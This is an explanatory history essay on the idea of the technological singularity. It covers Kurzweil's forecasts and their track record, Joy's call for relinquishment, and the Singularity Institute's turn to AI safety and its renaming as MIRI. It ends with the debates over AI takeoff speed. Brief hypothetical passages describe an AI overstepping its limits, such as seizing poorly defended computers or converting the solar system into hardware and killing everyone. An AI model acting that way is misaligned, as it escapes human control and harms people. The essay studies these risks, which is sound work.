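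Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by 2029. He set the singularity at 2045 because he thought machine intelligence would by then be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He thought growth would still be finite in that year, and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their minds.

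Kurzweil expected most people to enhance their brains. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and link its neurons to computers, until most human thinking took place outside biological tissue. He considered the result human because it would descend from human civilisation. Moravec had told Vinge that he intended to keep pace with the growth of intelligence, and Kurzweil in effect extended that prospect to everyone.

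Kurzweil turned the singularity from the point at which forecasting fails, as Vinge had described it, into a forecast. He admitted that in the 1980s he too had found it hard to see past the "event horizon", but after twenty years of thought he believed people could say meaningful things about what lay beyond. He also welcomed the singularity, calling it "the goal of our civilization" in 2001. The young Yudkowsky had wanted it just as much but thought somebody had to build it deliberately, whereas Kurzweil expected ordinary commercial competition to bring it about through millions of small improvements.

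Kurzweil's book also changed what its readers learned about earlier writers. He credits von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, though Ulam's sentence mentions only acceleration. He quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion but, as Chalmers later did, leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. He does keep Vinge's phrase about a runaway "beyond any hope of control" in the passage he quotes just above Good's.

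### Fifteen lists of milestones

The chapter includes a chart of the time between successive major events in the history of life and technology. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the events fall roughly on a straight line. To show that he had not picked the events to fit, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got much the same line.

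The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled those lists, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they were less independent than Kurzweil made them sound. One list had come without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other lists had influenced both the dates he added and his guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

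The chart's straight line is suspicious. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the chart's next event comes two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later. Each gap is about half the time that remained before the present. If every gap were half the remaining time, infinitely many events would fit in before 2005, so the chart, read literally, has the kind of mathematical singularity that Kurzweil said he did not expect. A simpler explanation for the line is that people remember more events from recent times, so a similar chart drawn in 1905 might well have shown everything converging on 1905.

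### Where is the ceiling?

Modis's main objection was that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had already argued that new technologies replace exhausted ones, and that computing as a whole would not approach its physical limits in this century. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, answered that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Both men accepted that there was a ceiling but disagreed about how high it was.

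Modis tried to estimate the ceiling on computing power from what Kurzweil called the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. He correctly pointed out that an exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. But he argued that growth tends to become noticeable once it reaches at least a few percent of its ceiling, so computing power could grow by a factor of less than 100 after 2045. Kurzweil had forecast a factor of more than 10²⁶. Modis based his rule on US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, though nobody yet knew the ceiling for transistors.

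His own forecasts have not been accurate. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors per chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. The newest Intel processor on his graph had about 3 billion, and ten years later the best chips had 114 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for about a decade at a third of the population. By 2022 about two-thirds of the whole world was online.

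The milestones gave a more even result. An exponential trend implied new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. His S-curve put the next at about 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than his curve had implied and fifteen years later than the exponential trend had. He expects the next around 2050. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and for the new study he took one of his lists from ChatGPT and edited it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that his faith in S-curves needs the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials.

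### How the forecasts turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86 percent accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower. The table covers some forecasts from the 2001 essay and the 2005 book.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010 | A Japanese machine reached that speed in 2011 |
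| Glasses and contact lenses write images onto the retina by 2010, and computers vanish as separate objects | Wrong |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight by about 2015 | Powerful weight-loss drugs arrived in 2021, but they work mainly by reducing appetite |
| Computers read and understand documents by the 2010s | Right, a few years late |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain by the early 2020s | About a hundred times too little |
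| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works by 2025 | Wrong |
| Computers pass the Turing test by 2029 | Language models passed short versions by 2025 |

Kurzweil was worse at economics. He opened the 2001 essay by promising readers $40 trillion, because share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth. In his book four years later, he described the same period as an "Internet bubble" in which prices had risen far beyond what exponential growth could justify.

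The missed forecast for computing per dollar is the most damaging to his law. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the hundredfold shortfall appears even in Kurzweil's own data. Yearly doubling from 2001 to 2023 would have meant 22 doublings, and the shortfall leaves about 15. The average doubling time was therefore about seventeen months, whereas his law predicted that it would keep shrinking from a year. The same blog post projects that $1,000 will buy at most 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2045, where Kurzweil had forecast about 10²⁶. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045 but, according to the post, avoids numerical predictions.

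Yet AI has advanced roughly on his schedule. Companies made up for the expensive computing by spending far more on it, which is the second of his feedback loops. They also developed the software without having to copy the brain, the approach he had considered most promising. With three years left until 2029, no AI can do everything a person can, but the date looks much more plausible than it did in 2005.

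### Joy's call to stop

In the autumn of 1998 Kurzweil met Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was alarmed and published a response, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), in *Wired* magazine. He accepted most of Kurzweil's forecasts about what technology would be able to do and concluded that people should stop some of the research.

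Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A single engineered virus can start an epidemic, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He imagined a plague designed to kill selectively, and "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines that outcompetes living things and destroys the biosphere.

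Joy did not trust defences such as the kind of immune system Drexler had proposed, in which tiny machines would protect the biosphere, because he thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He wanted "relinquishment", an agreement to give up the most dangerous technologies and the research behind them, with inspections and an ethical code for scientists. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international treaty in 1972. The model is awkward because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making the weapons. Joy himself saw another difficulty, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and nobody could easily separate peaceful uses from military ones.

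Kurzweil replied in the 2001 essay that a broad ban would deny people cures and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise. He also argued that good and bad technologies were too entangled to separate, a point von Neumann had made in 1955. To support it, Kurzweil quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society.

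Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, for instance on machines able to replicate in the natural environment. The two men later wrote a newspaper article together criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Kurzweil relied on defensive technology to deal with the remaining danger. He pointed out that people had kept the damage from computer viruses small, and thought they would try much harder against anything deadly. That is a good reason to expect effort, but it does not show that the effort would come in time. Timing matters more in an epidemic because deaths cannot be reversed, whereas a company can restore its files from a backup after an attack.

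### Who controls the machines?

Joy and Kurzweil argued mostly about replication and misuse, but Joy had first been disturbed by a passage from Kaczynski, quoted in Kurzweil's book, about people becoming dependent on machines. Kaczynski thought people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines revolting. Joy also quoted Moravec's suggestion that robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until human beings could no longer afford to live. Both are early descriptions of gradual disempowerment, which could happen without a plague or a laboratory accident, so the bans Kurzweil was willing to accept would do nothing to prevent it.

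Kurzweil said much less about controlling AI than about controlling nanotechnology. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in *The Futurist*, he wrote that people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He did not treat this as a reason to stop developing AI. His main advice in the 2005 book was to strengthen society's liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, because the machines would develop within that society and reflect its values. This assumes that machines pick up the values of the people around them. The young Yudkowsky had made a similar assumption, that intelligence brings goodness.

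Kurzweil could be calm about controlling superintelligent machines because he expected people to merge with them. If the machines are extensions of people's own minds, nobody has to restrain them as a separate party. But this argument depends on the merger happening in time. Kurzweil expected AI to reach the human level in 2029 and quickly surpass it, and he expected the robots that would connect brains to computers at about the same time. If the robots are late, people will have to live alongside more capable machines without having merged with them. So far AI has kept fairly close to his timetable, but nobody has built the robots.

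## How did a movement to bring on the singularity become one to make AI safe?

In June 2002, Yudkowsky complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the singularity and responded with "blank incomprehension" whenever they talked about influencing it. Yudkowsky had spent the previous two years at the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found to build the machine that would bring the singularity about. Before the end of the year, he concluded that the machines he had once planned would have killed everyone. The institute took much longer to change course. By 2013 it was concentrating on mathematical research into AI safety and no longer had "singularity" in its name.

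### Racing nanotechnology

When Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, he set 2010 as the target date for AI and added that 2005 would be better. These dates were based on his guess at how long people had before somebody developed nanotechnology and used it in a war that could sterilise the Earth, not on when he thought AI was most likely to arrive. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* reports that in 1999 he had expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. He thought AI was the best way to create a superhuman mind, which could prevent such a catastrophe.

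The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to do so again. Volunteers would develop its core as open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Companies would adopt early versions as programming tools, and the profits would pay for better ones. A nonprofit would fund the last stage, probably on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". If American laws became too inconvenient, he was willing to move the project to Australia or even China.

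Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the initial money. The founders were still in a hurry, but they soon set aside the open-source project and the new industry because Yudkowsky now believed a small private team might manage alone.

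In January 2001 Yudkowsky defended the hurry on a mailing list, against a correspondent who favoured nanotechnology and thought that superhuman AI offered "only certain disaster". He replied that the order in which the two technologies arrived was what mattered. A friendly AI could help people to survive nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would only make AI more dangerous, since it would provide computers so powerful that anyone could create AI by brute force, without understanding it. Stopping progress was no answer, in his view, because people would have to stop it for ever. He gave humanity's chance of survival as a product:

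P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

He wrote, "I think I know how to build a Friendly AI". If he was right, the last factor could be fairly high, and the obvious way to raise the product was to work faster.

### Where Friendly AI came from

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had not thought that anyone needed to make AI friendly. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, he reconstructed his argument of 1997. Either some things are truly right or nothing is. If nothing is, all actions are equally good, so the possibility makes no difference to any decision. Let p be the probability that some things are truly right, and V the value of building a superintelligence in that case. The expected value of building one is then

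p × V + (1 − p) × 0

which is positive whenever V is, however small p may be. Yudkowsky took V to be positive because people had failed for 2,500 years to find out what was right, and a superintelligence would succeed.

He later realized he had assumed, without saying so, that anything truly right would compel every mind that understood it. If that is false, a superintelligence could understand perfectly what people mean by "right" and still do something else. It is also doubtful that outcomes would have zero value in a universe with no moral order, because people would still prefer to stay alive.

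Yudkowsky noticed this second problem in 2000 when, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life were meaningless. He justified spending time on the question by thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and probably didn't want to die. He then worked on how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality in case it found none by itself. He considered this a small fix to a sound plan, but it made him think about morality in enough detail to program it, whereas he had previously left the subject to the superintelligence.

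The book-length paper *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods would fail as the AI improved. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. Vinge had also dismissed confinement and concluded that people could do little, but Yudkowsky concluded that safety depended entirely on the machine's goals.

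The paper includes a safeguard against the AI improving too fast for people to follow. The programmers would regularly confirm that they had checked the AI and found nothing wrong. If it made more than 50,000 improvements to itself without a confirmation, it would stop trying to improve and call them. If the count still reached 51,000, it would go into stasis until they arrived. An AI that fully understood the reason for the pause would probably be safe without it, but Yudkowsky thought a less complete design could already understand enough to accept a request to slow down.

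He argued that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a machine without such ancestors would not share the tendency. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to "race at maximum speed to superintelligence". He expected it to become something like an operating system for the solar system, which would stop people from harming one another and offer each person a six-billionth share of the solar system. He dismissed the worry that only the rich would benefit, because a Friendly superintelligence would not care how much money anyone had. This answers the worry only if the project succeeds. The paper's table of contents puts a minus sign beside regulation and beside relinquishment, which was Joy's remedy, and a plus sign beside "selective support".

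Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone. He observed that people immediately recognise this as unfriendly. He hoped that an AI could fully understand the judgement behind their reaction, but an AI could understand that judgement without caring about it.

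### The end of the hurry

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he had retreated a little at a time, conceding each objection and then finding a new justification for the same plan. In late 2002 he began to think of a superintelligence as an "optimization process", something that steers the world towards whatever its goals rank highest. On this view, becoming more capable makes a machine better at achieving its goals but does not make it morally good. Bostrom had illustrated the same point in 1998 with the example of a machine that makes park benches.

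Yudkowsky then reconsidered what his 1997 designs would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had "proposed and intended to build the gun" and to put it to his own head. He had believed that a singularity, if people lived to see it, would be too intelligent to go wrong. Now he decided he had to stop and admit he did not know how to build a safe AI. He also realised that he was not "being graded on a curve". Being more careful than the competition was not enough, because even the most careful AI project could kill everyone.

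His 2001 formula shows why this undermined the case for racing to build AI before nanotechnology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Friendly AI is certainly possible, AI has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and its makers have an 80 percent chance of making it Friendly. The chance of survival is then 40 percent, and hurrying to give AI a 70 percent chance of coming first raises it to 56 percent. But if the makers have only a 1 percent chance of making AI Friendly, the same hurry raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Research that improves the makers' chance from 1 to 10 percent raises the chance of survival to 5 percent without any hurry.

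Yudkowsky told this story six years later, in essays meant to teach people to reason better, and stories told to teach a lesson tend to have a clear turning point. He admitted that he didn't trust his memory and found his old work too painful to reread. But documents from the time support the outline. In January 2001 he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI. In 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he warned that even the term "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The change was probably less complete than he made it sound. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under the 2008 essay, he wrote that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody would pay for it and computers kept getting faster.

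On an undated page of his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes *The Plan to Singularity*, the principles he wrote for Singularitarians and *Creating Friendly AI*. He kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and combined it with an argument about goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A mind able to modify itself would likewise tend to keep its goals, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the whole future. Yudkowsky therefore came to see the explosion as a reason to get the goals right beforehand, rather than a reason to hurry.

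The new strategy did not solve the problem of competitors. In a comment under the 2008 essay, a reader who was apparently Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called it risky. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for one group to wait, but it does not stop others from going ahead. A cautious group that falls behind can help only by influencing whoever is ahead. The institute was already beginning to promote Friendly AI to others in the field when it became a tax-exempt charity in 2001, according to Yudkowsky in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

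### The institute follows

Yudkowsky's decision to stop did not immediately become the institute's policy. According to Timelines, the purpose the institute gave on its tax forms changed in stages.

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | To create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | To develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI, and to foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, and to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
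| 2013–2015 | To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

In 2000 the institute planned to create the AI itself. By 2013 its stated purpose covered an AI that anyone might create, although the full statement still allowed the institute to build one "as necessary". The purpose stated on its forms changed after some of the staff had changed their views and before others had. The institute cancelled Flare, the programming language for its own AI, in 2003. Yet in 2008 it helped to pay for OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. Eleven interns worked on the project that summer, six years after Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody knew how to build general AI safely. Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

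In *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), the charity evaluator GiveWell described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI that far surpasses human abilities. So the institute had a reputation as a safety organisation more than two years before it changed its name.

### Three schools

In September 2007, Yudkowsky published *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a one-page essay that many later introductions to the subject rely on. He complained that people mashed different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He divided the ideas into three schools and gave each a mild core claim and a strong one.

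| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people should expect more of it than in the past | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what they will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
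| Intelligence explosion | Technology that improves minds creates a feedback loop, because better minds improve technology | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, so superintelligence arrives quickly | Good and Yudkowsky |

The last strong claim compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, a single improvement produces a total of about ten, including itself, before the process stops. If the average is above one, the process continues until something else stops it.

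The three core claims are compatible. Technology might speed up until it produced minds better than ours, which would then improve themselves and make the world very strange. The strong claims conflict because each implies something different about the period after the first such mind. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is predicting events that the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that research will continue at its old pace, whereas the explosion school expects it to speed up once the researchers think as fast as transistors switch. The explosion and event horizon schools also conflict, though Yudkowsky gave no example. The explosion school claims that superhuman minds will quickly produce superintelligence, which is a prediction about what such minds will do, and the event horizon school holds that no one can predict that.

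These distinctions are useful, but they also favour their author's view. They separate the intelligence explosion from Kurzweil's forecasts, so the number of transistors on a chip could stop growing without affecting Good's argument. They also define the other two schools by strong claims that are easy to reject. Vinge had already weakened his claim by 1998, saying only that the future would be less understandable. His 1993 essay also describes a runaway process that produces ever better minds, so he belongs in the third school as much as in the second.

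The event horizon school used the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who cannot predict any of its moves can still confidently predict that it will win. Safety research depends on predicting outcomes this way, from a machine's goals, without knowing how the machine will achieve them.

Yudkowsky also described a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", the vague idea that some "crazy nerds" expect something huge to happen. This separated the three serious schools from the ridicule that all of them attracted. He left out other definitions because he thought most of them lacked premises and conclusions. That criticism is fair to his example, the Extropians' definition of the singularity as the date when technological development is fastest, but not to von Neumann, who had argued from the size of the Earth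 and the speed of new weapons to a crisis of government. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the term, and his list doesn't show that it had once referred to institutions. The list doesn't mention danger either. None of the three schools' claims implies that the outcome will be good or bad, so the case for safety research needs the separate argument about goals.

Much of this had been said before. In Hanson's 1998 symposium, in which Yudkowsky took part, Bostrom and Sandberg had each separated three ideas that the word "singularity" combined. Yudkowsky mentioned neither Bostrom nor Sandberg. He added the distinction between mild and strong claims and the observation that the strong ones conflict.

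Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about what "singularity" meant. In a letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, he insisted that the word properly meant the arrival of minds superior to human ones and the failure of prediction that would follow. In 2007 he assigned the two parts of that definition to different schools, and he had joined the one that makes predictions.

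### The Summits

While Yudkowsky was separating his ideas from Kurzweil's, the institute was running conferences with Kurzweil's help. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and another every year until 2012. The investor Peter Thiel had matched $100,000 in donations to the institute the previous winter and joined its board of advisers in February. In the winter of 2010–2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 more.

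The August 2010 Summit in San Francisco probably had the largest consequences. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to start DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, both spoke there. Through the Summit they met Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. An institute whose leading thinker had stopped trying to hasten the singularity thus helped some of the people who wanted to build general AI find money, though they might well have found it elsewhere. This is still firmer evidence of influence than most of the history offers, because the Summit connected particular founders with an investor who then funded them.

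The Summits, held under the institute's name, also continued to use "singularity" in its broad sense. In December 2012 the institute sold them to Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Joshua Fox, a supporter quoted in Timelines, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute.

### Dropping the word

Earlier that year Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and his colleague Anna Salamon published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They said they would not defend several claims that people associated with the word "singularity", nearly all of which belonged to Kurzweil's version. They did not assume that computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, that better hardware would produce better software, or even that progress in AI would speed up.

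On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had agreed to give up its old name as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). In its market research, researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and they recommended a general name, like those of university departments. When people objected that "MIRI" did not explain what the institute did, the answer was that this was "a feature, not a bug". A commenter quoted in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was glad to lose the word "singularity", saying it had "pretty much lost its meaning".

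In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses and that it had acquired utopian and almost religious associations. Most of this had nothing to do with his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. Yudkowsky later told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that it had become a "suitcase word" full of incompatible meanings and that he had stopped using it. By then he disagreed with Kurzweil about almost everything associated with the word. He thought that nobody could use a graph to predict when AI would arrive, that the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than in the following forty years, and that good outcomes would take hard work.

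These explanations are mainly about clarity, but the word "singularity" was embarrassing as well as confusing. The two problems are hard to separate, since a reader who takes a safety researcher for a prophet of immortality has misunderstood the research and is also less likely to fund it. The replacement terms help distinguish the motives, because clarity requires a narrower term, while a vaguer one can be enough for respectability. In their papers, Muehlhauser and Salamon used the narrower term "intelligence explosion", as did Yudkowsky, who distinguished it from general speedups in economic or technological growth. The institute deliberately chose a vaguer name. Clearer thinking therefore explains much of the change in the papers, while the new name owes more to respectability and the sale of the Summits.

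The timing supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had described the confusion over the word "singularity" in 2007, yet the institute kept it in its own name and that of its conferences for more than five years. The word attracted audiences and donors, and it became a liability only as the institute tried to win over academics and careful philanthropists. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained at length why his organisation did not plan to recommend the institute. Muehlhauser's admirers credit him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation.

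Yudkowsky's account slightly oversimplifies the word's history. On his website he says that it had "a much narrower meaning" when he and the Atkinses founded the institute, and that it acquired "unsavory connotations" later. But in his letter of March 2000, four months before the founding, he already complained that people often used it to mean the rapid pace of change. The Extropians had been arguing about its meaning in 1996.

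Later editing has also made the word "singularity" look less important than it was. In the current text of *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky worries in 2000 about "my intelligence explosion project" and reflects that Atkins is "paying for MIRI right now", thirteen years before MIRI had that name. The word "Singularity" remains only once, in a sentence about lie detectors.

There is little sign that the new name caused the change in the institute's work. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, before it sold the Summits. When the new website opened the following February, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) said the institute had already moved from "movement-building" to technical research.

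## Why did the debate turn to how fast AI would take off?

After AI safety researchers gave up the word "singularity", they argued mainly about how long takeoff would last, and much less about whether technology as a whole was speeding up or whether anyone could imagine the world afterwards. Hanson had decided as early as 1998 that timing was the main point in dispute, and Vinge had distinguished "hard" and "soft" takeoffs in 2003. The speed of takeoff had practical consequences that the older questions lacked. Governments and competitors can react if takeoff lasts thirty years, but if it lasts a weekend, nobody will have time to notice a mistake and correct it, and the owner of the first machine to take off may overtake the rest of the world.

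Bostrom's 2014 book gave rough durations for different speeds of takeoff. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Few people have kept to these definitions, and much of what researchers now call slow takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's standard.

### One project or a whole economy?

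Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about takeoff speed in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

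Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools for its own work. By 1968 Engelbart's group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what was coming better than almost anyone, but his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if nobody should believe in UberTool, anyone should believe in a small team of AI minds that takes over the world.

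Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. A better text editor saves a programmer time but doesn't make her better at thinking of the next program, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves its own ability to design. He used the term "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

The two men also relied on different parts of history. Hanson's main precedents were farming and industry, which made some groups much richer than others but spread widely. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and preferred the origin of life and the arrival of the human brain, after which the winners had no serious rivals. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but he explained the difference by saying that information had since come to leak much more easily. Chimpanzees cannot copy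 a human brain the way farmers can copy a neighbour's methods. The choice of precedent therefore depends on how easily competitors can copy advances in AI. Yudkowsky added that copying might not be enough, since an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

His other analogy was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added layers of uranium and graphite without starting a self-sustaining reaction, until one more layer was enough. An observer who extrapolated from the earlier layers would have expected that layer to make little difference. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks slow progress so far proves that progress will stay slow, but it does not show that AI research has such a threshold.

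Hanson also expected the change to be fast. In other work from 2008, he estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since the rise of industry. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether the acceleration would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

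The development of AI since then partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies have systems of roughly similar ability and copy one another's methods within months, as Hanson would expect. But Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and today's systems rely far more on a few general learning methods than on hand-entered knowledge.

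Speed can also make an advance more local. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Rivals would have to speed up their copying just as much to keep the gap from growing.

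### A test for slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test of takeoff speed based only on world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

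Suppose the world economy grew 3 percent this year and the growth rate then doubled every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 percent. Output would double in the four years from the second to the fifth, just before the first one-year doubling began, so this takeoff would count as slow. Yet in about six years the economy would go from ordinary growth to doubling within a year. If the growth rate quadrupled every year instead, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192, the one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling had finished, and the takeoff would be fast. "Slow" describes only the order of these doublings, so a slow takeoff could begin next year.

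In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that he expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build somewhat worse AI before anybody built the incredibly capable kind, and the somewhat worse AI would already transform the economy and military power. Believers in fast takeoff often replied that human brains are not very different from chimpanzees' brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano thought this comparison misleading because evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. Engineers try to make AI useful at every stage, so he saw less reason for its usefulness to arrive all at once.

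In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected weaker systems to have radically changed the world by then. People who expect a slow takeoff should therefore expect more upheaval from imperfect AI. Anyone can check this part of the theory before powerful general AI exists.

Output is a convenient but imperfect measure. An AI might become able to take over computers, or to do most AI research, well before its work appears in economic statistics. Laws and slow-moving industries could also keep output down while AI's abilities rose gradually, and that gradual development would then count as fast under the test.

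Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) avoided this problem by measuring what AI could do rather than what people used it for. It defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming general AI arrived by 2100, Davidson gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three months, a 50 percent chance that it would last less than three years, and an 80 percent chance that it would last less than ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes such a path as continuous but still very fast.

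### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In November 2021 Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage. He particularly disliked the claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner. The effect comes sooner only when counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, and people who disagree about takeoff may also disagree about that date. If both men expected superintelligence in 2040, Christiano would expect far more disruption in 2035 than Yudkowsky would. But someone who believes in a threshold might expect AI to cross it by 2030, in which case the fast takeoff would have the larger effect from then on.

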